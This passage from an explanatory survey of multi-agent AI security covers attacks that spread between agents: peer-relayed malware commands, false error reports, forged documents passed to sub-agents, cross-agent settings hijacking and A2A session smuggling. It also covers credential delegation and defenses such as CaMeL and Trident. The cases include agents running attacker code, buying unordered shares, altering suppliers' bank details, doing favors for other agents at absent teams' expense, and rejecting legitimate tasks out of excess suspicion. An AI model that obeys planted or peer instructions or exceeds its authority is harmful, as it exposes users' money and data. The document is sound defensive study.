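One claim about trust between agents is that 82% of models will carry out a harmful request from another agent, even some that refuse the same request from a user. The figure comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried to make 17 models install malware that would give an attacker control of the computer, using three test applications:

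| Test | How the harmful command reached the model | Models that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A user supplied the text of an infected document | 7 of 17 (41.2%) |
| Document store | The agent found hidden text in a stored document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |
| Peer agent | An agent that had read the document passed the command on | 14 of 17 (82.4%) |

The percentages are shares of models, not attempts, so they don't mean that a peer's request succeeds 82% of the time. Ten models refused to run the command when the user asked directly, but eight of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, ran it when a peer asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran it for the user but not for the peer.

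The direct and peer tests differed in their instructions as well as in who made the request, which makes their results harder to compare. In the direct test, the user asked the agent to judge whether any of the text was malicious and to run it only if it was safe. In the peer test, the agent's standing instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. Both sets of instructions mentioned security, but only the direct request asked for an inspection. Some of the models may have been more lenient in the peer test because of these instructions, not because they trusted another agent.

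A later version of the paper weakens the contrast further. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models with six variants of the harmful prompt, apparently counting a model as having failed if it gave way on at least one. Seventeen models complied with the direct request and all 18 complied when it came from a peer agent, so the gap shrank from 41 percentage points to about six. The later results are more worrying for security overall, but they give much less support to the idea that models trust agents more than people.

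The later version also tested the effect of restricting agents' tools. When the receiving agent had only a tool for checking a network connection, none of the three models did any harm at a peer's request. They picked out the network address the tool needed and ignored the rest of the request. With a more flexible tool, all three ran the attacker's command.

### False reports that redirect a system

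Triedman and colleagues studied a different weakness, in which the attacker's text looks like an error message. A user asks the system to open a file or webpage. The sub-agent that opens it reports an error and a false explanation of what must be done to access the content. The orchestrator, which is supposed to work around errors, then has another agent run the attacker's program.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with up to four models each, and ran every variant ten times. In the main test, which used a malicious webpage, attacks succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. The paper's results for individual models imply somewhat higher averages, from about 49% to 77%.

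Older prompt injections, which address a single agent, succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user asked for it directly, but the false error report got systems built on GPT-4o to run it in 58% to 90% of trials. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, but a file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

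Trail of Bits reproduced the basic attack with Google's software kit for agents and extended it to malicious tools and poisoned memory. It demonstrated these attacks without giving success rates. One demonstration shows why the position of a check matters. Trail of Bits added a model that inspected everything arriving from the web, but the attack still worked because the harmful text came in with the user's request, inside a link the user had copied.

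### Whether the effect has weakened

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old. Wang and Mannby's study, from November 2026, tested two current products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each paired a strong orchestrator with a cheaper sub-agent: Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The table shows how many of 180 answers were wrong because of a forgery.

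| Product and forgery | Orchestrator read the files | Cheaper model alone | Orchestrator with cheaper sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by an archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, false correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, false note by an archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
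| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
| Codex, false correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |
| Codex, several sources repeating a false claim | 0 | not tested | 0 | not tested |

The main problem arises when a weaker model reads the evidence and the orchestrator relies on its account. Delegation to an equally strong model caused almost no errors. The paper's title slightly overstates the problem, because with five forged documents, Claude Code did much better than Haiku 4.5 did alone.

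The abstract states that the orchestrators made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials when they read the files themselves, but this is true only of selected forgeries. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 172 of the 180 false correction notices without a sub-agent. Wang and Mannby also forced the products to delegate, by taking away Claude Code's file tools and instructing Codex to use a sub-agent. In normal use, an orchestrator could open the file to check a doubtful claim. The attack also failed in a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search.

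Explicit instructions to the reader failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them. Unsupported claims from another agent have also become much less persuasive, at least to the best models. In simulated conversations, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never gave up a correct answer merely because another agent contradicted it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 58% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%. But the first three models accepted a forged document in 91% to 100% of cases in the same simulations, where they had no files to search.

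Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- In a test system of six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for direct injection.
- *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests that would shift power, found slightly more caution towards agents. In one group of requests aimed at individuals, models refused 4.7% of those from an AI agent and 2.8% of those from a person.
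- In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), agents acted on an unauthorized request at similar rates whoever had sent it.

None of these studies repeats the 17-model test, so they can't show exactly how much its result has changed. Together they suggest that current models don't trust a message more because it comes from another agent. The remaining weakness has more to do with what evidence a model sees, since a good model that would notice a forgery can't do so if it receives only another agent's summary.

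Even without an attacker, agents can be too obliging towards each other. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested pairs of agents on software tasks in which one could do the other a favor, sometimes at the expense of absent teams. GPT-6 Luna made the requested change in 56.0% of cases and refused in 7.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 46.5% and refused in 2.0%. In the remaining cases, both models mostly took no action.

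### Cases in real products

Two agents can affect each other without exchanging a message. Many programmers use more than one coding agent on the same project, and each agent keeps its settings and instructions in files. After earlier reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, vendors began preventing agents from changing their own settings without permission. In September 2025 he showed that an agent could still change another agent's settings. In his demonstration (Embrace The Red, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*), planted text hijacked GitHub Copilot, which then changed Claude Code's settings. The next time the programmer used Claude Code, it loaded the new settings as if the programmer had chosen them and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

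Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Microsoft decided it didn't need an immediate fix. That may be defensible, since the attack starts with an ordinary prompt injection and works only if the programmer uses both agents. But a vendor that protects only its own agent's settings leaves its competitors to protect theirs.

A month later, a case arose within a single company's product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* describes a flaw, disclosed by the security company AppOmni, through which agents with few permissions could enlist more powerful ones to extract data. Okta, which sells identity-management software, uses the case to argue for checks on every handover.

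Unit 42 studied longer exchanges between agents with different owners. The A2A protocol lets two agents hold a conversation and remember it, so the receiving agent can ask questions before it answers. In two demonstrations, a user's financial assistant asked a malicious outside research assistant for market news, and the research assistant made a series of extra requests before answering. In one demonstration, the financial assistant revealed its instructions and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The user would normally see only the market news.

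Unit 42 hadn't seen this attack in real use. It doesn't regard the attack as a flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that keeps the context of a conversation would allow it. It considers the risk lower when one organization controls all the agents. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection for AI systems.

### Trust that doesn't pass on automatically

The assistant may have good reason to trust the mail agent, and the mail agent may have to rely on the emails it reads, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should trust the emails. A simple rule is to treat a message as no more reliable than the least reliable source behind it. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the sources that went into message $m$, then

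$$\text{trust}(m) = \min\{\text{trust}(s_1), \dots, \text{trust}(s_n)\}$$

Under this rule, the mail agent's summary is trusted no more than a stranger's email, however reliable the mail agent is. Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of the source to each input and adding to that record at every step, so that the system can block a forbidden route, such as one from an email to a payment. Ordinary software has to keep this record because a deceived model could get it wrong.

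If the rule applied to whole messages, it would cover nearly everything an accounts department handles. Labels on summaries in memory have the same drawback. The department would do better to track the account number separately and let the invoice number and date through.

### Messages in a fixed form

Another defense is to let agents exchange only certain kinds of values. The mail agent might return an invoice number, an amount and a date, but no free text. Trail of Bits gives the example of a weather agent whose memory for temperature units accepts only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". Messages restricted this way can't carry a planted instruction, or a false error report if errors must come from a short list.

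A fixed form, like a strict schema for a tool's arguments, does little to stop false facts. In Wang and Mannby's tests, every wrong answer was one of two names, and any form would have accepted either.

A fixed form also excludes useful information that nobody planned for. If the paper supplier writes that half the delivery arrived damaged and the department should pay only part of the bill, the mail agent can't pass this on. It also can't mention that an email looks suspicious unless the form has a field for doubts. Triedman and colleagues point out that multi-agent systems are useful largely because they adapt to unexpected reports, and that defenses might block this adaptation along with the attacks.

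### Independent checks at critical points

The graph of the accounts department helps show where a check would do the most good. Every route to the payment agent goes through the assistant's message to it. A reliable check on that message protects the payments from errors in the mail, records and weekly summaries, though those errors can still reach the manager's report.

The check has to use something other than the message itself. In a test with 40 runs per version, Wang and Mannby tried several ways to make an orchestrator less dependent on its sub-agent:

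| Defense | Wrong answers in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 |
| A warning that the files may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator reads the original record itself | 0 |

The samples are too small to rank the three defenses. A simple warning did surprisingly well, but an attacker who knew about it could presumably write a more convincing forgery. None of the defenses would help against a forgery without visible flaws. Opus 5 accepted 175 of 180 such forgeries when it read the files itself.

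Software can also score each message for trustworthiness. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested a method based on the model's internal attention. The method detected more than 70% of malicious messages even when three of four agents were compromised. It would be a useful alarm, but a department that relied on it alone could still pay many false invoices.

Unit 42 recommends that a person confirm actions with serious consequences through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a notification on the manager's phone. It also suggests comparing the conversation with the user's original request throughout and ending it if it strays. This comparison could have stopped the trade, because a request for market news doesn't require buying shares. But it could also end a conversation when an outside agent asks a sensible but unexpected question.

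All these checks reduce the savings that made delegation attractive. Cheaper models can cost a tenth as much per token, according to Wang and Mannby. With five forged documents in the files, Claude Code's orchestrator averaged 6.3 tool-use turns when it searched the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. An orchestrator that rereads everything its sub-agents have read loses most of these savings, so it makes sense to reread only the records that a payment or another serious step depends on.

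Making agents more suspicious can also keep them from doing legitimate work. In *Conartist* (2026), a study of single agents that operate a computer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to reject suspicious screens outright. Its overall score for completing the user's legitimate tasks was only 41.67%, and its score under the more obvious attacks was zero. A group of agents that all behaved this way might stop work whenever one of them received a strange email.

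Trail of Bits advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents. The accounts department could drop the mail agent and let the assistant read the email itself, so that it would see the sender's address and the odd wording. But the assistant, unlike the mail agent, can order payments, and this change would expose it directly to any instructions a stranger has hidden in an invoice.

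## What credentials prove along a chain of delegation

The office assistant can order payments because its harness holds a credential that permits them. Much of what engineers have learned over decades of controlling credentials applies to agents. But authority now passes from the manager to the assistant, then to the payment agent and sometimes further, and a credential that proves a lot at the first step may prove very little by the third.

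### How a person lends access

Suppose the manager wants the assistant to read invoices in an online accounting service. If the manager handed over a password, the service couldn't tell the assistant from the manager. OAuth, the usual standard for lending access, avoids this. The manager logs in at an authorization server, a program that issues credentials, and approves a list of permissions called scopes. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to each request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, the authorization server establishes who is asking and what access they have, and the service that holds the data checks that the token is meant for it and covers the request, then applies its own rules.

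Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that such tokens don't prove identity and recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a secret key. The client has to prove with each request that it holds the key, so a thief needs more than the token. DPoP shows that the right program is making a request, but it doesn't show why the program is making it.

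### Three ways to pass authority on

Suppose the bank has its own agent that carries out transfers. A payment request then goes through two hand-offs, from the assistant to the payment agent and from the payment agent to the bank's agent. The credential that comes with the request determines what the bank's agent can verify.

| Credential the payment agent presents | What the bank's agent can verify | What it can't verify |
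|---|---|---|
| The manager's original token | The manager approved this access, and it hasn't expired | Which agent is using the token |
| A new token exchanged for the original | Whom the request is for, which agent is acting, and with what permissions | Whether the agents passed the request on faithfully |
| A service account that several programs share | The request comes from the company's software | Which agent sent it, and who asked for it |

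Reusing the original token gives the payment agent every permission the assistant had, including access to records the payment agent doesn't need. According to an article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, each further hand-off today either reuses the token or has no token at all. In a hand-off without a token, for example, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks another agent to summarize them. The second agent then works with customer records, although no policy gave it access.

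A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a hurried team that lets a purchasing agent use an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The team has to piece together what happened from chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs.

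### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the second option in the table. Before contacting the bank, the payment agent sends the authorization server the token it received, which identifies the manager. It can add a second token that identifies itself. It also requests specific permissions at a specific service. The server checks the tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

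The new token can allow impersonation, in which case the bank can't distinguish the payment agent from the manager. Or it can record a delegation, with both of them named. In plain words, its contents might then be:

```
on behalf of:   accounts manager
for use at:     bank
permission:     make payments
acting now:     payment agent
acted earlier:  office assistant
```

The last line helps an investigator, but the standard lets the bank base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main contents. So if the company learns that an attacker controls the assistant, it can't rely on the bank to refuse requests that came through the assistant, and the authorization server has to stop issuing the tokens.

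The standard allows narrower tokens but doesn't require them. An agent can even carelessly request too much access, because every permission it requests applies at every service it names. If the payment agent asks to read and to pay at both the records database and the bank, it requests $2 \times 2 = 4$ kinds of access when it needs only two.

The old and new tokens also have no lasting link. If the manager revokes the assistant's access, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to revoke that token too. This could be serious if the token lasts a month rather than a minute.

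Companies also record delegation inconsistently, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). The proposal would give every token separate fields for the registered software, the person who authorized the action and the agent that carries it out. It is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

### Four questions about a request

A receiver needs the answers to four questions, and credentials can settle only three of them.

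| Question | What can answer it | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Authentication | Is this really the payment agent? |
| May the sender delegate it? | Authorization | May the payment agent order a transfer for the manager? |
| May the receiver do it? | Authorization | May the bank's agent take this amount from this account? |
| Does it serve what the user asked? | Neither | Did the manager want this supplier paid, at this account number? |

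Systems often don't check whether the sender may delegate. The O'Reilly article points out that agents can prove who they are and still carry out actions that no person authorized. Token exchange has an optional field that names who may act for the manager. The authorization server can check this field before it issues a new token.

Writing the user's request into the token works well as an answer to the last question if the manager knows the details in advance. NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, a standard that allows much finer permissions than "make payments", such as one payment of a certain amount to a certain account. But if the manager says only "pay the invoices due this week", the assistant has to get the amounts and account numbers from the invoices. The token then records the assistant's understanding of the request, including any mistake in it.

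### Authority as an overlap

A good rule for limiting borrowed authority is that an agent should be able to do only what the user may do, the agent may do and the task needs. If $U$, $G$ and $T$ are these three sets of permitted actions, the agent's authority is their overlap:

$$A = U \cap G \cap T$$

Along a chain, each agent starts from the authority that the previous one had:

$$A_0 = U, \qquad A_k = A_{k-1} \cap G_k \cap T_k$$

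Authority can therefore shrink at a hand-off but never grow. For this to work, $G_k$ has to include what an agent may ask others to do, as well as what it may do itself. Otherwise the company would have to give the assistant access to the bank just so that it could pass this access on. In a similar example from the O'Reilly article, a bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make a payment, and only the banking agent needs the power to move money.

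Suppose the manager may approve payments of up to \$20,000 and the assistant may order payments of up to \$1,000. The payment agent serves several departments, so its own limit is \$50,000, and the bank's agent can transfer up to \$250,000. The largest invoice due this week is for \$900, and the paper supplier's is for \$640. For each payment, the overlap is simply the smallest amount that applies:

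| Who acts | Own limit | What the step needs | Authority left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | \$20,000 | | \$20,000 |
| Assistant | \$1,000 | Payments of up to \$900 | \$900 per payment |
| Payment agent, after the first hand-off | \$50,000 | \$640 for the paper supplier | One payment of \$640 |
| Bank's agent, after the second hand-off | \$250,000 | The same \$640 | One transfer of \$640 |

Now suppose a planted instruction leads the assistant to order a \$30,000 payment. A payment agent that checks only its own limit will pay, although not even the manager could have approved this amount. The payment agent is then a confused deputy. Under the overlap rule, the request fails at the first hand-off.

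The rule does not protect against the stranger's false account number. The manager is authorized to pay the paper supplier, the assistant to order a payment of \$640, and the payment agent to make it. The task calls for that payment, and every token is genuine. If the agents sign their messages, the signatures prove that nobody changed the account number after the assistant sent it. The bank's agent carries out the request as written, and the stranger receives \$640.

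The stranger might get more than that. People set the limits in $U$ and $G$ in advance, but $T$ often depends on what the assistant has read. If the stranger also sends a false invoice for \$1,000, the task seems to need \$1,000, and the payment goes through. If the assistant is deceived, the only dependable limit in this example is the \$1,000 that a person set, and even that applies to each payment separately.

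### What the standards cover

A token for the records database shouldn't work at the bank. The standard *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, lets a client tell the authorization server which service it wants a token for, so the server can restrict the token to that service. Another draft by McGuinness points out that the server may ignore the request and issue an unrestricted token, and the client has no standard way to find out.

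The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to name the server each token is for, and requires servers to check that each token was meant for them. A server that follows this rule won't accept a token that an agent received for use elsewhere. However, WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, notes that authorization is still optional in MCP and that people still widely omit both requirements. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

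*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements in the July 2026 version, none of which introduces a new concept. Under one of them, when an agent needs more permissions partway through a task, the client should keep the permissions it requested earlier when it asks for the new ones. This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, but permissions can accumulate during a long task. The overlap rule would instead drop each permission once the task no longer needed it.

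Sub-agents are a bigger gap. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, acknowledge that MCP authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser. But agents increasingly work for users who aren't present, or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. In August 2026, MCP's two lead maintainers made a standard method for handling both cases one of their priorities.

A2A, the standard for messages between agents, does less to control authority. Agents can sign the cards that describe their abilities, so the payment agent could check that it had found the bank's real agent. The O'Reilly article argues that this helps establish identity but doesn't prove that a particular action follows from someone's earlier decision. Its author is developing the Agent Identity Protocol to fill this gap. The protocol, which is still at an early stage, uses tokens that record the whole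 chain of delegation.

NIST has no finished standard for agent identity either. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can identify agents and control their access. NIST (2026) also asked for comments on ways to prevent prompt injection, so it evidently sees some connection between that problem and agent identity. The proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, so it would not cover a case like Unit 42's malicious research assistant.

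*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on November 10, reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses and still calls the demonstration "planned". NIST has also published two blog posts on agent identity, and in September it finalized guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the guidelines as advice for government agencies and cloud providers. They should help against theft, the best-documented way that agents' tokens have caused harm.

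### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft that talks to potential customers on other companies' websites. Hundreds of companies had given it OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that attackers obtained these tokens and, starting on August 8, 2025, used them to copy data from more than 700 organizations. The data copied from one of them, the internet company Cloudflare, included support cases, contact details and 104 other access tokens.

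The attackers used the chat agent's tokens directly, and each organization's systems accepted them as genuine. They didn't need to deceive the agent or plant any text. Much the same could have happened to an ordinary program with the same access. The systems got the first of the four questions wrong, because the requests didn't come from Drift.

Kolhe, who works at Okta, blames the lack of a shared way to revoke tokens. Drift revoked its credentials on August 20, but Cloudflare didn't hear of the theft until August 23 and couldn't replace its own exposed tokens before then. But Kolhe dates the copying to August 8–17, and Google's threat intelligence team says it continued until at least August 18. By either account, most of it happened before the revocation, so faster detection would have helped more than faster sharing. Binding the tokens to a key might also have helped, unless the attackers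 had stolen the key too.

Kolhe traces ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent product Agentforce, to a similar gap, since separate systems share no proof of what an agent is allowed to do. Someone could plant instructions in a customer record, and an agent that read the record might then send data to an outside address. Unlike in the Drift thefts, the token would be held by the agent the company had approved, so replacing it wouldn't solve the problem. Salesforce responded by restricting the addresses to which its agents can send output, which limits what a deceived agent can do regardless of who is asking.

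### How far identity can go

NIST's post makes a good case that agent security is largely an identity problem. It argues that companies have struggled for decades with the main weaknesses, such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access, and that agents make them worse by acting faster and less predictably. Limiting access also has an advantage over training a model to be careful, because the limits still hold when the model is wrong.

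Past incidents give this view some support. The thefts from Drift's customers affected more than 700 organizations, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims. Exposed or overly broad tokens also contributed to the Cline and Amazon Q compromises. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a stolen token is easier to detect than a deceived agent.

Several readers objected in the comments below NIST's post. One wrote that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that an agent can stray from what the user intended even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. Some of these readers sell competing products, but the false account number shows that their objection is sound. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that existing frameworks can handle simple agents, but that delegated authority is still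 an open question for more autonomous ones.

In the payments example, better credentials cut the largest possible payment from \$50,000 to \$1,000. A company that still uses shared service accounts should probably start with them. But the assistant needs authority to pay suppliers, and it can still use that authority to pay the wrong one. "Mainly an identity problem" is therefore a fair description of many companies' current weaknesses, but it doesn't describe well what remains after they fix them.

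## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training, filters and better credentials make an agent less likely to pay the wrong person, but they can't rule it out. A company can instead assume that a stranger's text will eventually fool the model, and limit the damage in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out the most serious action an agent can complete before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

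In OpenAI's example, which involves no attacker, an invoice agent detects that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked for, so a spending cap alone isn't enough. The Frontier Model Forum says the most dependable limits sit outside the model's reasoning, where nothing in the context can override them.

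### Planning before reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the agent's work between two models, which he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. It returns its results under placeholder names, so the privileged model can tell the software to display a summary that the privileged model hasn't read.

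DeepMind's researchers found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent would then send the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model never read the notes.

CaMeL closes the gap by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks that record against the company's rules before every tool call.

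Suppose the accounts manager asks the office assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice. The privileged model sees only this request and the list of tools, and might write:

```
email   = latest_email_from("paper supplier")
amount  = quarantined_model("What is the total?", email)
account = quarantined_model("What is the account number?", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

The interpreter fetches the email and marks it as outside text. If the email contains a hidden request to forward the department's correspondence, the quarantined model may well be deceived, but it can't send anything, and no line of the program sends an email. The amount and account number are marked as outside text too. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a rule that account numbers must come from the company's supplier records. This one came from an email, so the interpreter stops or asks the manager.

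A better program would look up the account in the supplier records, so the payment would go to the right place even if the email contained a different account number. The amount would still come from the email, so the company would need another rule to cap it or compare it with the order. It would also need a rule to stop the assistant from copying account numbers from emails into the supplier records.

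These rules provide much of CaMeL's protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with the rule checks switched off, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the checks on, every attack failed. In the reruns, when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. Without rule checks, whoever wrote the file could then control the agent, even though the privileged model had not read the file.

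CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists among CaMeL's gaps. If the manager pasted a stranger's email into her request, the privileged model would process the email as part of her instructions.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test set, with comparable task performance. Later measurements support the claim about attacks but not the one about performance. In *Trident* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4.1 completed 82.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defense and 42.3% with CaMeL. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 86.6% and 46.4%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded with either model. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system.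 CaMeL also needs more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

Some of the loss comes from how the tests worked. In the *Trident* comparison, a refused call ended the run, whereas a real product could ask the user. But many useful tasks can't be planned before someone has read the material. If the manager says "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", the steps depend on the email's contents.

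Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on outside content in this way, so *Trident* introduces a new test set, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on outside content in 43 of 45 tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 others, its rules blocked a call because it depended on outside data, even though the call contained nothing from an attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information.

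CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model's own resistance to attacks. That seems very useful for an agent that moves money, and much less so for one that drafts meeting agendas. Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, withstood every attack in the AgentDojo test without any defense, and it completed nearly twice as many tasks as it did with CaMeL. But those attacks are old and never change, and Claude Opus 5's resistance fell sharply against the stronger version of Shade, which is a reason not to rely on such a score.

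### Letting the email shape the plan

Several designs from 2026 let a little outside information back into the plan to recover the lost tasks. *Trident* does this with three models. A planner chooses the actions without ever reading outside text, which is left to a data model that has no permissions. A policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request and the administrator's standing rules, and finishes before the other two start on the email. Ordinary software checks everything the models produce.

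The planner can query the data model, but it receives only answers from a short fixed list. One query might check whether an email contains an invoice, and another which of three suppliers on file sent it. There are $2 \times 3 = 6$ possible pairs of answers, so at this point an attacker can at most choose which of the six the planner receives. The planner can't read anything longer, such as an account number, but it can pass it to a tool if the rules allow.

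The software measures these answers in bits. An answer with $k$ possible values costs $\log_2 k$ bits, so the two questions cost about 2.58 bits together. News of whether a call succeeded usually costs another bit, because an attacker may be able to influence that too. If the administrator allows $\beta$ bits of answers and $\sigma$ bits of such feedback, outside text can steer the agent into at most

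$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different courses of action, with everything else held fixed. The team proved this and checked the proof by computer.

In practice, the bound still leaves many courses of action open. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and even 24 bits in total allow nearly 17 million courses of action. The team set the budgets too high to affect its main tests, and credits those results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's review.

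The rules are the more practical part for an accounts department. In one of the team's examples, a caterer's emailed invoice contains a planted line giving new bank details. A standing rule permits payments of up to $5,000, but only to an account from the company's own vendor records. Because the new account number came from the email, the software refuses the payment without asking the user, so a hurried user can't approve it by mistake.

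The table shows the team's results for GPT-4.1. FIDES, which labels information, appears twice because its released version can also ask the user to approve a call that its rules would otherwise block. The attack success rates are for the case where the user approves every request.

| Design | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: attack success |
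|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Trident doesn't always outperform other defenses. With Sonnet 4.5, it completed 64.4% of the attacked ReplanInject tasks, while FIDES with approvals completed 75.2%. Trident also costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run on this test set, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent. The team used older models because newer ones resist the attacks in these test sets too well to show what a defense adds.

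Writing the rules before reading the email clearly helps. In Progent, another system in the comparison, a model updates the rules as tool results come in, so planted text can cause it to widen the agent's permissions. When a user approved every update, 7.0% to 41.8% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

### Protecting several agents at once

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a system of three such agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the agent that read the database both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the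 whole request, including the summary, as coming from its user, planned accordingly, and emailed the data to the attacker.

The fix is to send an instruction for the receiving agent's planner to read and, separately, a set of sealed values that the planner doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with the separate channels. Most of the protection came from giving each agent its own CaMeL, at least against these fixed attacks.

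On a set of industrial tasks, the individual copies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. Models that plan better seem to be less affected by not seeing the data.

*Kaer* deals with a sub-agent that fails and has to tell the planner why. The planner receives the sub-agent's report only as one of a few fixed conditions, so the sub-agent can trigger a new plan but can't write it.

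Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about data to test only whether outside text could change the agents' plans. Without those rules, the mail agent could pass the stranger's account number to the payment agent as a sealed value, and the payment agent would use it.

### False data that picks a branch

A plan written in advance usually contains choices. If the manager asks the assistant to pay an invoice that matches the order and report one that doesn't, the program must use the quarantined model to check whether the invoice and order match. A supplier's document that falsely confirms the match can change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". The assistant then follows the plan and pays the invoice.

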